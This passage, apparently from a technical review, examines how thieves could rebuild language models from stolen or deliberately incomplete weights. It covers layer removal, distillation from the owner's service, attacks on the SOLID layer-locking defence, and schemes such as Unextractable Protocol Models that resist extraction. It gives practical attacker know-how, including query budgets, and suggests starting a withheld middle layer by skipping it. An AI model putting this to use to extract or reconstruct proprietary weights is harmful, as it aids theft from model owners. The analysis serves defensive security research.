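Shrestha and colleagues simplified the method by discarding the published answers and having the intact model answer each prompt instead. They removed a quarter of the layers, chosen by block influence, and trained on a single 80-gigabyte GPU. One run used about 50,000 general instructions from the Alpaca dataset, and another used about 90,000 prompts from Dolci, a newer collection. The next table shows what share of their original scores the models kept after the Dolci run. MBPP+ is a set of short programming tasks described in ordinary language.

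| Model | Seven multiple-choice tests | Four generative tests | GSM8K | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | XSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 63% | 76% | 63% | 39% | 75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81% | 47% | 33% | 28% | 40% | 86% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 86% | 46% | 26% | 39% | 30% | 88% |
| Mistral-7B | 82% | 42% | 40% | 51% | 72% | 7% |

With Alpaca prompts, Llama kept 91% of its multiple-choice performance and 62% of its generative performance. It kept only 32% of its generative performance when trained on Dolci's published answers instead of the intact model's answers.

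Guessing would average about 32% on the seven multiple-choice tests. Llama averaged about 64% when intact and 58.8% after retraining, so it kept roughly 83% of its margin above guessing, still well above the 63% retained on generative tests.

Arithmetic remained weak too. On the one-digit problems, the three larger models averaged 29% after losing a quarter of their layers. Retraining helped, but Llama reached only about 50%, compared with 60% before any layers were removed.

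Retraining restored more of the model's performance when fewer layers were missing. After retraining, Llama kept 86% of its generative performance with two layers missing, 80% with three, 70% with six and 63% with eight. Those layers had low block influence, but a thief cannot ensure that the missing layers do. Shrestha and colleagues also removed layers from the top of Llama downwards, the pattern an interrupted theft might leave. With two layers missing, the model kept 87% of its GSM8K score but only 4% of its XSUM score. This may be because losing late layers tends to destabilise a model's writing, as they had found elsewhere.

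### Training for one test

Shrestha and colleagues tested whether more targeted retraining could close the gap by training the shortened model for GSM8K alone. They had the intact model generate eight answers to every problem in the training set, almost 60,000 in all. They then trained all the shortened model's weights on about 54,000 of these answers, making two passes on three GPUs, and tested it on new problems.

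| Model | Layers removed | GSM8K, shortened | Best score after retraining | Intact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 | 0.9% | 51.5% | 79.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 | 2.1% | 65.2% | 89.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 8 | not given | 11.3% | 46.1% |

Retraining can achieve more than these figures show. Llama reached 60.1% on the same test after the broader Dolci run, even though that run trained only a small set of added weights. Mistral also did better after that run, at 18.2%. Only Qwen gained from the specialised training, and its layers had been chosen using GSM8K problems. Narrow training data may have held Llama and Mistral back.

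After the Dolci run, reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers raised Qwen from 33% to 42% of its original GSM8K score and Mistral from 40% to 61%. Mistral's score held through 1,500 training steps and then fell sharply.

Shrestha and colleagues say they have not shown that recovery is impossible. They mostly studied what someone can do with one GPU and a moderate amount of data. Wang, Lyu and colleagues also leave open whether large-scale retraining would work. An owner who treats these scores as the best a thief could achieve is assuming that the thief has a small budget.

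### Half the layers and 94 billion tokens

NVIDIA researchers tested much longer retraining. In *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice*, Sreenivas, Muralidharan and colleagues (2024) removed 16 consecutive layers from the 32-layer Llama 3.1 8B but kept the last layer. They trained the remaining 4.5 billion parameters on 94 billion tokens by distillation, in which the shortened model learned to match the intact model's probabilities at every token.

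Meta had trained the original model on 15 trillion tokens. The retraining used about 0.6% as many, still roughly 300 to 600 times the number Gromov and colleagues used in their short retraining runs. NVIDIA did the retraining on 32 machines with eight high-end GPUs each, which a company or government could manage but a thief with a single GPU could not.

The table compares the original with the shortened model, called Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B-Depth. The "tuned" columns give results after further training on math, code and instructions.

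| Test | Original, base | Half depth, base | Original, tuned | Half depth, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 65.3% | 58.7% | 69.4% | 61.2% |
| GSM8K | 48.6% | 16.8% | 83.8% | 71.1% |
| MBPP (programming) | 42.3% | 30.7% | 72.8% | 60.3% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 24.8% | not given | 72.6% | 42.7% |

Sreenivas and colleagues presented this as strong performance given about 150 times fewer training tokens, but acknowledged that removing layers had hurt the base model's reasoning. A second model of the same size, with all 32 layers kept but each made narrower, scored 41.2% on GSM8K before tuning. Losing entire layers evidently harms reasoning more than losing a similar number of weights spread through the model.

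Shrestha and colleagues later examined NVIDIA's released half-depth model, which had not gone through the tuning stages. They trained it further on the intact Llama's answers to Dolci prompts, but it reached only 23.9% on GSM8K, about half the original base model's score. It also still did badly on the one-digit arithmetic problems. The intact Llama had solved 58% of these, compared with 13% after pruning, which is close to the rate from guessing among ten digits.

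The two sets of results are consistent. Distillation alone left reasoning weak, and NVIDIA's math and code training then restored much of the GSM8K score. Programming recovered less, and a 30-point gap remained on HumanEval. Nobody seems to have run the arithmetic test on the tuned version, so it may still have the same weakness despite its high GSM8K score.

NVIDIA may also not have used the best available method for so large a gap. The earlier *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (2024) recommends matching the intact model's internal vectors as well as its output when many layers are missing, but NVIDIA matched only the output here.

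A thief would also have to compare the result with models that anyone can download. Gemma 2 2B, a smaller open model, scored 7.4 out of 10 on a conversation test where the tuned half-depth Llama scored 6.2. Half of a much stronger model might still be worth rebuilding. At least one developer finds it worthwhile to start from a larger model's weights. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes a family of models made by repeatedly pruning and distilling a parent model, at a much lower cost than training each from scratch.

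### Correcting the damaged model's own attempts

The method in *ShortOPD* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) recovers written reasoning considerably better than training on fixed answers. The researchers first tested whether correct answers had disappeared from a shortened model or had only become less likely. They removed four of the 36 layers of Qwen3-4B-Instruct and had it try each GSM8K problem repeatedly. The shortened model solved 49% of the problems with one attempt and 91% with 64 attempts, while the intact model solved 88% with one. The shortened model did much worse at programming, solving only 20% of the HumanEval problems even with 64 attempts, while the intact model solved 75% with one.

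Fixed answers do not correct the mistakes the damaged model actually makes. In training it always sees the correct beginning of a solution, but in use it has to continue from its own errors. Zhang and colleagues therefore have the shortened model write an answer y to each prompt x and run the intact model over the same text. Training then minimises

average over positions t of D( P_intact(next token | x, y up to t), P_short(next token | x, y up to t) ),

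where D measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. For each position they use the intact model's 100 most probable tokens and the combined probability of all the others. This is called on-policy distillation, because the text comes from the model in training.

Training the damaged model to match the intact model on the damaged model's own answers works less well when those answers start to loop. Once a sentence has repeated several times, the intact model also predicts another repeat, so the two models' predictions barely differ and the training signal nearly vanishes. Zhang and colleagues measured a difference about 35 times smaller on repeated text than on ordinary text. Their method detects loops, shortens the answers while loops are common, and lengthens them again as the model recovers.

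The study removed nine of 36 layers from each of four models and compared this with ordinary training on the intact model's written answers. All scores are for GSM8K.

| Model | Intact | Nine layers dropped | Trained on the intact model's answers | On-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 88.1% | 1.1% | 32.8% | 62.7% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 92.9% | 0.5% | 36.0% | 85.8% |
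| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 93.1% | 0.8% | 62.3% | 75.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 94.5% | 0.2% | 58.7% | 87.3% |

The 4B Thinking model received an extra round of math training, so its result looks slightly better than it should. Two further passes over the prompts raised the Instruct model's score from 62.7% to 72.7%. The first pass took 8.5 hours on one eight-GPU machine.

GSM8K is the most favourable of these tests. With reasoning on, the 8B model fell from 81.8% when intact to 47.4% after recovery on a set of harder math problems, and from 81.7% to 49.4% on HumanEval. Over all eight generative tests, the four models regained between 56% and 75% of the original average. Even so, the results suggest that a model missing a quarter of its layers can reason again after retraining on a modest budget.

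Recovery was limited to the kinds of prompts used in training. When retrained without math prompts, the 4B Instruct model reached only 8% on GSM8K, and without programming prompts it solved fewer than 1% of the HumanEval problems. Someone rebuilding a model therefore needs training prompts for every ability they want to restore. Rewarding correct final answers could not replace training on the intact model's probabilities. When Zhang and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to the damaged 4B model, it stayed below 1% on GSM8K because it almost never produced a correct answer to reward. Shrestha and colleagues saw gains from reinforcement learning only after training on the intact model's answers had repaired much of the damage.

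Researchers have tried the same approach on models that lack neurons instead of layers. *ReCal* (2026) finds that training on the intact model's answers only partly restores reasoning, and follows it with on-policy distillation. *Improving the Chain-of-Thought Compressibility of Pruned Reasoning Models via Long--Short Contrastive Pruning* (2026) reports that removing a quarter of Qwen3-8B's parameters lowered its average score on AIME problems from 61.4% to 2.2%. The score then recovered to 41.7%, or to 48.5% with a better choice of which neurons to remove. That choice required running the intact model before the removal, which a thief cannot do.

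All the layer-removal experiments with on-policy distillation used models of 4 or 8 billion parameters and removed the layers with the lowest block influence. Patches worked better on larger models, and retraining might too, but no one has shown this for written reasoning.

### Recovery depends on access to the intact model

The best retraining data come from the complete model, so an outsider has to get them from the owner's service, if there is one.

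Thangarasa et al. and Shrestha et al. needed roughly 50,000 to 90,000 written answers, which a service that returns only text would supply. At 500 tokens each, 90,000 answers come to 45 million tokens, which would be a lot for one person but perhaps not for a business customer, so a limit on volume might not stop a patient thief, especially one with several accounts. The owner could also hide the model's reasoning and return only its conclusions, which would leave much less to train on.

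On-policy distillation needs more than this, because the thief would have to submit text written by the damaged model and receive 100 probabilities for every token in it. Zhang and colleagues' shortened model wrote about 250 million tokens during one training run. An owner can block this method by not returning probabilities for text that users supply, and the thief would then have to train on written answers instead. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on-policy distillation reached 62.7% on GSM8K, while training on written answers reached 32.8%.

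If the stolen model has never been released, the thief cannot query the intact version and has to retrain on public datasets or answers from other models. In Thangarasa and colleagues' experiment with six missing layers, retraining on published solutions gave 43.8%, compared with 66.6% for retraining on solutions written by the intact model. A thief with a large budget might make up part of this difference with more data, but none of these studies tested that.

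The customer with locked layers, by contrast, runs the complete model on their own premises, so they can collect as many answers as their hardware can produce without the vendor seeing the queries. If the output projection is open, they can also compute every probability that on-policy distillation requires. Limits on a public service don't stop this customer, so the vendor has to rely on the choice of locked layers.

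## Experiments on models whose layers were deliberately withheld

Huang and colleagues tested how well a vendor can protect a model by locking a few of its layers and leaving the rest open. They attacked their own system, SOLID, as a dishonest customer might, on five models with 1.3 to 70 billion parameters. The results are direct evidence of what someone can do with an incomplete copy, at least with the methods tested.

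### Rebuilding the locked layers

The attacker replaces the locked layers with new ones of the same design, which start with random weights, and trains on answers collected from the working model. The main attack adjusts every weight, including those of the open layers. A second attack trains only the new layers. A third ignores the open layers and trains the new ones to reproduce the locked part's output vectors.

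The smallest training set has 51,000 examples, half of them general instructions from the Alpaca dataset and half practice questions published alongside MMLU. The largest set has 500,000 examples and adds conversations, math problems and more instructions. The main attack trains on the data for five epochs, or three for the 70B model.

Huang and colleagues measure success by the distillation ratio. If I is the set of locked layers, the ratio is

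R(I) = (average score of the rebuilt model) / (average score of the original model).

They calculate it for each of 16 benchmarks and average the results. The table shows some of the scores for Llama-2-70B, which has 80 layers, after the main attack with 51,000 examples. TriviaQA is a set of trivia questions that the model answers in writing.

| Test | Original | Bottom two layers locked | Top two locked | All 80 locked | Guessing |
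|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 80.7% | 50.5% | 79.1% | 50.8% | 50% |
| MMLU | 63.1% | 23.2% | 63.6% | 23.0% | 25% |
| TriviaQA | 73.5% | 0.0% | 52.7% | 0.0% | about 0% |
| GSM8K | 53.2% | 0.0% | 27.8% | 0.0% | about 0% |
| HumanEval | 25.0% | 0.0% | 13.4% | 0.0% | about 0% |
| Average distillation ratio | 100% | 21.7% | 74.9% | 22.6% | about 23% |

A ratio of 22% means that the attack failed completely, not that the attacker recovered a fifth of the model. Eight of the benchmarks are multiple-choice, and guessing on those while scoring zero on everything else would give a ratio of about 23%. On PIQA, for example, guessing gets 62% of the original model's score.

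With the bottom two layers locked, the attacker did no better than with all 80 locked, which means training a 70-billion-parameter model from scratch. Nobody can do that on 51,000 examples. Having the real weights for the other 78 layers therefore gave the attacker no advantage with this much data, but the result doesn't show what the attacker could achieve with much more.

Locking the top two layers protected the model far less. The attacker recovered about two thirds of the original model's margin over guessing, though only about half of its scores on math and programming. This is the closest direct evidence on an interrupted theft, in which the thief probably lacks the top layers, but the thief would also need a way to query the original to do the same.

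An experiment on image models gave a similar result. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) describes an attacker who measures a device's power use to recover a network's weights from the first layer upwards, until the method fails. The attacker keeps the recovered layers, gives the others random weights and trains the whole network. The more layers the attacker had recovered, the less training data they needed. But the networks were small, and the largest had 21 layers.

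Withholding only the output projection offers weak protection. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used queries alone to recover it for two OpenAI models for under $20, apart from an unknown change of coordinates. OpenAI and Google then changed their services to make the attack harder or more expensive.

Collecting more answers helped the attacker only when the missing layers were at the top. For Llama-2-7B, increasing the number of examples from 51,000 to 500,000 raised the ratio from 86.5% to 96.9% with the last layer locked. With the first layer locked, it rose from 25.3% to 25.8%, still about the level of guessing.

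When a vendor locks a model's bottom layers, customers can still adapt it almost as well. Llama-2-70B adapted to math scored 62.4% on GSM8K with the bottom two layers locked and 64.1% with none locked. Locking more layers can lower accuracy further. After the same kind of training, Llama-2-7B scored 29.0% with one layer locked but only 21.8% with five.

### Predicting the result without running the attack

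Attacking the model once for every possible choice of locked layers would take too long, so SOLID uses a shortcut called distillation difficulty:

DD(I) = average loss of the model with random weights in the layers I, before any training.

Huang and colleagues measure this loss on about 1,500 examples, with three sets of random weights. SOLID locks layers one by one from the bottom of the stack, stopping when the loss reaches 95% of what it would be with random weights in every layer. It locked one layer in Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, and two in Llama-2-70B, Phi-2 and Phi-1.5.

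The justification for the score is that training moves the weights of a large model so little that the loss at the start predicts the loss at the end. In four of the models, layers with a higher score tended to be harder to rebuild, with correlations between the score and the distillation ratio of −0.92 to −0.98. But the argument fails in OPT-350M, a small older model, where the correlation was only −0.33. With random weights in the second pair of layers, OPT-350M had a loss of 9.3, not far below the 10.9 of a completely random model, yet after training it recovered 91% of the original's average score.

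### The position of the locked layer

Huang and colleagues also locked every second layer of Llama-2-7B in turn and ran the main attack on each version. For this comparison, they divided the average scores instead of averaging the ratios, so guessing corresponds to a ratio of about 31%. The last column, calculated from their figures, shows how much of the original model's margin above guessing the attacker recovered.

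| Locked layer (counting from 0) | Loss before training | Distillation ratio | Margin recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any tested layer from 0 to 14 | 10.3–11.3 | 30–32% | about 0% |
| 16 | 10.4 | 37% | 8% |
| 18 | 9.5 | 44% | 18% |
| 20 | 8.9 | 51% | 29% |
| 24 | 6.1 | 69% | 55% |
| 28 | 3.4 | 80% | 71% |
| 30 | 3.1 | 86% | 80% |
| All 32 layers | 11.2 | 31% | 0% |

Huang and colleagues describe a transition near layer 14. Locking one layer below that point protected the model as well as locking 32 layers. *Enhancing the Resilience of LLMs Against Grey-box Extractions*, an earlier version of the work, also reports this result. Protection weakened gradually when the locked layer was above the transition. Performance on written math recovered more slowly than the average suggests. With layer 24 locked, the rebuilt model scored 0.8% on GSM8K, compared with 20.2% for the original.

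In the other models, the attack began to succeed at quite different depths. In Mistral-7B, which also has 32 layers, it largely failed until the locked layer was around layer 24. In Phi-2, which also has 32 layers, only locking the first pair of layers gave strong protection, and locking the second pair let the attacker reach a ratio of 56%. Phi-1.5 behaved like Phi-2.

Withholding a pair of layers near the middle protected OPT-350M best, but the ratio was still 81%. Guessing alone would give about 61% because the original model is weak, so the attacker recovered about half of the original's margin over guessing. Locking the bottom layers, as the Llama results suggested, would have protected this model less.

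The training data also shaped these results. With layer 16 of Llama-2-7B locked, the rebuilt model scored 43.2% on MMLU, close to the original's 45.8%, but 0.3% on TriviaQA, where the original scored 57.2%. It had evidently learned to answer exam questions like those in half of its training set, without recovering much general ability.

The attacker might have done better with a broader collection of text. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (2026) reports a related attack on a 600-million-parameter Qwen3 model, in which the attacker relearns the feed-forward parts from random weights. At every budget tested, recovery was more efficient on text close to what the owner had used than on other web text. An attacker usually doesn't have the owner's text, but could choose something closer to it than instructions and exam questions.

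### A theorem about the transition

Huang and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain why early layers protect more. It concerns an infinitely deep transformer whose layers have only an attention part. Each layer computes

φ(X) = X + AX,

where X has one row for each token. A is the attention matrix, calculated from X and the layer's weights. Row i of A gives the share of attention that token i pays to each token, so its entries are positive and add up to 1.

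In the theorem, the locked layer sits at a fraction α of the total depth. If α is below some threshold α*, the rebuilt model almost certainly ends up giving all tokens vectors that point in the same direction, so it can no longer tell them apart. Above the threshold, this does not happen for at least one model and one input.

The proof follows each column of X, which holds one coordinate for all the tokens. It splits the column into a part that all tokens share and the differences between them. One lemma states that every layer exactly doubles the column's sum, and therefore the shared part. Another states that a layer multiplies the differences by at most 1 + β, where β is less than 1. Relative to the shared part, the differences after L layers have therefore shrunk to at most

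((1 + β) / 2)^L

of their original size. If β is 0.5, 80 layers reduce them to about one ten-billionth.

This calculation applies whether or not an attacker has rebuilt a layer. The intact model has the same kind of layers, so its tokens should also become identical. According to the proof, the exception is when a column sums to zero, which happens only for an exceptional choice of weights in the rebuilt layer. The original weights would then have to be exceptional too, or the intact model would be as useless as the rebuilt one. The threshold appears only because the proof includes the doublings after the locked layer but not those before it.

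The lemmas also fail for ordinary attention. Take two tokens with attention rows (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5), and a column x = (1, 0). Then

x + Ax = (1, 0) + (0.9, 0.5) = (1.9, 0.5).

The sum more than doubled, from 1 to 2.4. It doubles exactly for every column only if each column of A adds up to 1, as each row does, which is true if A is symmetric. In a decoder-only model, a token cannot attend to later tokens, so the columns each add up to 1 only if every token attends only to itself.

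The limit on the differences also fails if the weights are large enough to concentrate attention. Suppose there are 20 tokens, and a column is 1 for the first, −1 for the second and 0 for the rest. Each of the first two tokens attends almost entirely to itself, nine of the others to the first token, and the remaining nine to the second. The layer turns the column into roughly 2, −2, nine 1s and nine −1s. The sum is still zero, so the column still consists entirely of differences, but its length has grown from √2 to √26. This is a factor of 3.6, while the lemma's limit is less than 2. Both proofs assume that the attention matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors, which a non-symmetric matrix generally does not have.

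The theorem may be true even though its proof is flawed, but it describes a model without feed-forward parts and does not predict where a real model's transition will be. Among three 32-layer models, the transition came near layer 14 in one, near layer 24 in another and after the first two layers in the third. The case for locking early layers therefore depends on the experiments.

### Random layers against skipped layers

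The experiments seem to contradict the removal studies. In Llama-2-7B, locking any one of the tested layers in the first half defeated the attacker. Yet skipping most single layers of the same model raises perplexity only slightly, which suggests that an attacker missing one layer could skip it and still have a working model.

Experiments that give a layer random weights start from a much worse model than experiments that skip a layer. With random weights in one of the tested layers from 0 to 14, Llama-2-7B had a loss of 10.3 to 11.3 before training. Assigning equal probability to each of Llama 2's 32,000 possible tokens would give a loss of 10.4, so one random layer made the predictions about as bad as uniform guessing. Skipping any one of 21 layers leaves perplexity below 6 on Wikipedia text, a loss below 1.8. The test texts differ, but that cannot explain such a large gap.

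The growth of the residual stream probably explains much of it, though Huang and colleagues did not test this. If a layer's normal update is a quarter as long as the stream and at right angles to it, skipping that layer rotates the next layer's input by 14°. Replacing the update with a random one rotates the input further, by an amount that depends on the random update's length.

| What happens to the layer | Error in the direction of the next layer's input |
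|---|---|
| Skipped | 14° |
| Random update of the normal length | 20° |
| Random update as long as the stream | 47° |
| Random update four times as long as the stream | 76° |

A new layer with random weights adds a vector of roughly the same length at any depth. Near the bottom of the stack, where the residual stream is short, that vector can outweigh it, but it matters much less near the top. This would fit the Llama-2-7B table, in which the loss before training falls from 10.4 at layer 16 to 3.1 at layer 30. The random vector also stays in the stream until the output, whereas a skipped layer adds nothing.

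The Phi-2 results support the idea that the starting point matters. Random weights did much less harm in its middle layers, and the loss was below 5 for every pair from layer 4 upwards. The attacker also rebuilt those pairs fairly well, with ratios of 59 to 88%.

The main attack may also have been too weak to recover from a poor initialization. It used a learning rate of 0.00002, which suits small adjustments to weights that already work. With 51,000 examples, training takes about 2,000 steps. By a rough calculation, a weight can move by only about 0.02 in that time, which is close to the typical size of the random initial weights.

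Two stronger attacks on the bottom layers also failed, which is evidence against this explanation for those layers. One used 500,000 examples and about ten times as many steps. The other trained new layers to match the locked part's output, with a higher learning rate and 30 passes over the data. But Huang and colleagues report these stronger attacks only for the bottom layers and, in part, for the last one. Their results for middle layers come from the main attack alone.

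A better attack on a withheld middle layer would begin by skipping it. The attacker could then retrain the shortened model, or insert a new layer that initially adds nothing to the residual stream and train it. Setting the last matrices in the new layer's attention and feed-forward parts to zero would make it add nothing at first. None of the three attacks on SOLID begins by skipping the layer.

Retraining results suggest how much difference this could make. Thangarasa and colleagues dropped six layers from a model and restored most of its GSM8K score by training on about 50,000 solutions. The attacker on SOLID had a similar number of examples and only one layer to replace, but the resulting model scored zero on GSM8K for every tested layer up to 20. The comparison is unfair in some ways, because Thangarasa and colleagues chose which layers to drop and trained on math problems. Skipping also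 stops helping when too many layers are missing. Sun and colleagues found that fine-tuning improved models with a few skipped layers but made models with many worse.

### Filling a gap from its neighbours

No study of deliberately withheld layers appears to have compared starting the missing layer from random weights with skipping it. The nearest experiment concerns layers lost by accident during training. When a model is spread over several machines, a failure can destroy a whole stage of layers. Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *All is Not Lost*, trained a 500-million-parameter Llama model while stages failed at random, and compared four ways to refill the gap: random weights, a copy of the previous stage, a plain average of the two neighbouring stages, and a weighted average.

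Copying worked much better than random weights, and both kinds of average worked better than copying. The weighted average, which performed best, is

W_i = (ω_(i−1) × W_(i−1) + ω_(i+1) × W_(i+1)) / (ω_(i−1) + ω_(i+1)),

where W_i stands for the weights of stage i and ω is the squared length of a stage's most recent gradient. A neighbour that is still changing quickly therefore counts for more. Someone who lacks one middle stage of a stolen model could calculate the plain average from the weights they have, without querying the original.

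Blagoev and colleagues did not test leaving the gap empty. In Sun and colleagues' tests on Llama-2-7B, leaving it empty did less harm than filling it with copies. Together, the two studies suggest that skipping is a better starting point than copying, and that copying is better than random weights. The evidence for this ranking is weak, because one model continued training after each replacement and the other did not.

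SOLID's results probably overstate how well withholding a single middle layer protects a model. Skipping the first layers, however, ruins the model, so an attacker who lacks them has no easy alternative to starting from random weights. For those layers, the results may be a fair guide to what an attacker with up to 500,000 answers can do.

Preparing a model for the loss of a stage can weaken this protection. Averaging the neighbouring stages cannot restore the first or last stage, since each has only one neighbour. Blagoev and colleagues therefore swap the first two stages, and the last two, for half of the training data. The second stage learns to do part of the first stage's work, and the two end up with similar weights. In a volunteer network trained this way, a thief who lacked the first stage could try a copy of the second in its place. The method also copies the embedding and output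 projection to the machines that hold neighbouring stages, so more participants have them.

### Giving customers a copy with fewer layers

Some proposals have the owner hand out an incomplete model on purpose. In *Offsite-Tuning*, Xiao, Lin and Han (2023) wanted to let a customer adapt a model to private data without sending the data to the owner or receiving the full model. The owner sends the bottom two and top two layers with a thinned version of the middle. The customer trains only the four outer layers and returns them to the owner, who puts them into the full model.

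The owner relies on the full model being clearly better than the customer's copy. Xiao and colleagues considered storing the weights in fewer bits or removing individual weights, but these copies stayed too close to the original. They chose to drop layers because it left a larger gap in quality and still let the customer train outer layers that worked in the full model.

The table compares the models before any training on the customer's task. The test average covers eight question-answering benchmarks, on which guessing would score about 25%.

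| Model | Layers in the copy | Did the owner distil the copy? | Test average, intact → copy | Perplexity on Wikipedia text, intact → copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 20 of 48 | yes | 41.9% → 37.7% | 20.4 → 25.1 |
| OPT-1.3B | 12 of 24 | yes | 42.5% → 39.2% | 31.5 → 38.6 |
| OPT-6.7B | 22 of 32 | no | 48.4% → 28.5% | 24.2 → 44.9 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 16 of 30 | no | 46.0% → 35.7% | 15.3 → 78.6 |

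GPT-2 XL kept about three quarters of its margin above guessing after losing more than half its layers. But the owner had used part of a large text collection to train the remaining middle layers to reproduce the full middle section's output vectors, which a thief could not do without access to those vectors. OPT-6.7B did not get this training and fell almost to the level of guessing, even though it kept more than two thirds of its layers. The copies also kept layers spread evenly through the middle of the model, whereas a thief is more likely to be missing a contiguous block.

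The distilled copies performed well enough to weaken the case for withholding layers. After training on the customer's task, the copy of GPT-2 XL averaged 45.4%, better than the intact model without that training. The full model with the returned layers scored 48.3%, so the customer gained less than three points by going back to the owner. The gap was much larger for OPT-6.7B, where the copy was not distilled and scored 35.6%, 17.4 points below the full model's 53.0%.

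*ScaleOT* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2024) replaces each less important layer with a small feed-forward network instead of dropping it. It estimates each layer's importance by trying many combinations of layers. With a quarter of GPT-2 XL's layers replaced, the copy's average test score fell only from 41.9% to 39.8%. After training on the customer's task, the copy scored 48.5%, while the full model scored 50.1%.

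With a gap of 1.6 points, a customer has little reason to return, so Yao and colleagues deliberately damage the copy. They keep only the strongest components of the attention matrices in its remaining original layers. This lowers the copy's average to 30.1% before training and widens the gap after training to 4.3 points. For LLaMA-7B, the trained copy scores 49.8% and the full model 58.2%.

The small replacement networks are also relevant to the dispute over SOLID. Yao and colleagues train them to predict the next token of ordinary text while the original layers stay fixed. This training does not use the intact model's answers or internal vectors, so a thief could try it to replace missing layers. The results suggest that useful substitutes for some middle layers can be trained from scratch. However, Yao and colleagues needed the full model to find which layers were easiest to replace, and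 almost all of their tests were multiple-choice.

Both systems also give the customer the early layers that SOLID would protect. The copies in Offsite-Tuning include the first two layers unchanged. Yao and colleagues rate the first layer as especially important and let the customer train the most important layers, so what they hand over probably includes the first layer too. The owner withholds middle layers, which are usually the easiest to do without. Xiao and colleagues leave open whether a customer could reconstruct the full model from the copy.

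## Making the remaining layers useless without the missing ones

Dropping and patching work because all layers read from and write to one residual stream, in which each coordinate keeps its meaning from layer to layer. Layer 12 can therefore use layer 10's output directly if layer 11 is missing. An owner can remove this advantage by using different coordinates in different parts of the model, or can try to train the layers to depend more on each other.

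### Weights that fit together only for a moment

Long and colleagues designed Unextractable Protocol Models for volunteer networks. The scheme uses the first approach to stop a participant from collecting every stage over time. At regular intervals, two machines with neighbouring stages agree on a random invertible matrix T. The first machine multiplies the last weight matrix of its stage by T, the second multiplies the first weight matrix of its stage by the inverse of T, and both delete T.

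In the following example, the stages exchange vectors of two numbers. V is the last matrix of stage 1, U is the first matrix of stage 2, and T is a quarter turn.

| Matrix | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| V | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| U | (1, 0) | (1, 2) |
| T | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| T⁻¹ | (0, −1) | (1, 0) |
| VT, the new last matrix of stage 1 | (0, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| T⁻¹U, the new first matrix of stage 2 | (−1, −2) | (1, 0) |

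Suppose stage 1 has computed the vector (1, 1) and only has to apply its last matrix. The three possible combinations are

old stage 1, old stage 2: (1, 1) → (2, 1) → (3, 2)

new stage 1, new stage 2: (1, 1) → (−1, 2) → (3, 2)

old stage 1, new stage 2: (1, 1) → (2, 1) → (−1, −4).

The two new matrices give the same result as the two old ones because T and its inverse cancel. Combining a new matrix with an old one gives a wrong result.

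The changes accumulate, so an attacker who held stage 1 at step 5 and stage 2 at step 9 would need the product T₆T₇T₈T₉ to join them, but would have seen only T₉. If the two steps were adjacent, the attacker would know the one matrix required, so the network makes newcomers wait two steps before giving them a stage.

In Llama 3.2 1B, the model used for most tests, T is a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix. Long and colleagues mainly use random orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length. Norm sits between the two stages, so they also move its learned scales into the weights that follow and add a matrix for computing each vector's original length.

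### The residual stream ties a stage to both neighbours

In a network without residual connections, a stage's first matrix depends only on the boundary below it and its last matrix only on the boundary above. An attacker could combine the first matrix from one copy of a stage with the last matrix from a copy made much later, as long as each matched the adjacent stage on its side.

A transformer prevents this. Let S stand for all the changes made so far at the boundary below a layer, and R for those at the boundary above. The layer receives hS instead of h, and the next one expects (h + f(h))R. The layer's own weights can produce f(h)R, but h bypasses them. The layer therefore needs an extra matrix in the bypass,

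Q = S⁻¹R, so that hS × Q = hR.

Q starts as the identity matrix and changes whenever either boundary changes. A real layer has two of these matrices, one for attention and one for the feed-forward part. Every stage must therefore match both of its neighbours, and the attacker has to collect all the stages within three consecutive steps, which is far less likely than collecting matching pairs one at a time.

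Long and colleagues estimate that the scheme, with a change every 30 seconds, adds about 3% to the response time of Llama 3.2 1B, 0.1% to network traffic and 10% to GPU memory use. After 10,000 changes, perplexity had moved by less than 0.01 at 32-bit precision. At 16-bit precision, rounding errors built up until the model was unusable, but updating a high-precision copy on disk solved this.

Training also works with the scheme, at least for small models. Three sizes of GPT-2 ended with almost the same loss as without it (3.17 versus 3.16 for the largest), and training took 1.6% longer. These runs used the Muon optimizer. The more common Adam and AdamW keep a running average of squared gradients, which nobody can convert to new coordinates because squaring discards the signs.

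### What it costs to realign the pieces

An attacker who has collected every stage, but at different times, can try to repair the mismatches by training. To measure how much compute this takes, Long and colleagues treated every layer of Llama 3.2 1B as a separate stage and joined copies that did not match at any boundary. The resulting model had a perplexity above 60,000, about the same as a model with random weights. They then fine-tuned it on FineWeb, a large collection of web text, and compared the compute used with the compute needed to train the same design from scratch.

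Reaching a perplexity of 20 took at least about 60% of the compute needed to train from scratch. Reaching 17 took about 80%, so the stolen weights saved at most about 4 billion of the 20 billion tokens that training from scratch required. Results were similar for Meta's released weights and for weights that Long and colleagues trained themselves on FineWeb. They also tuned the learning rate, which Huang and colleagues apparently did not do in their main attack on locked layers.

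Long and colleagues summarise such results in an excludability ratio:

E = compute needed to rebuild the model from what the attacker has / compute needed to train it from scratch.

Long's earlier paper set the stricter goal of making extraction cost more than training from scratch, which means a ratio above 1. A ratio of 0.6 falls short of that, but the later paper argues that any ratio above 0.1 probably still puts extraction out of reach for individual attackers when the model is very large.

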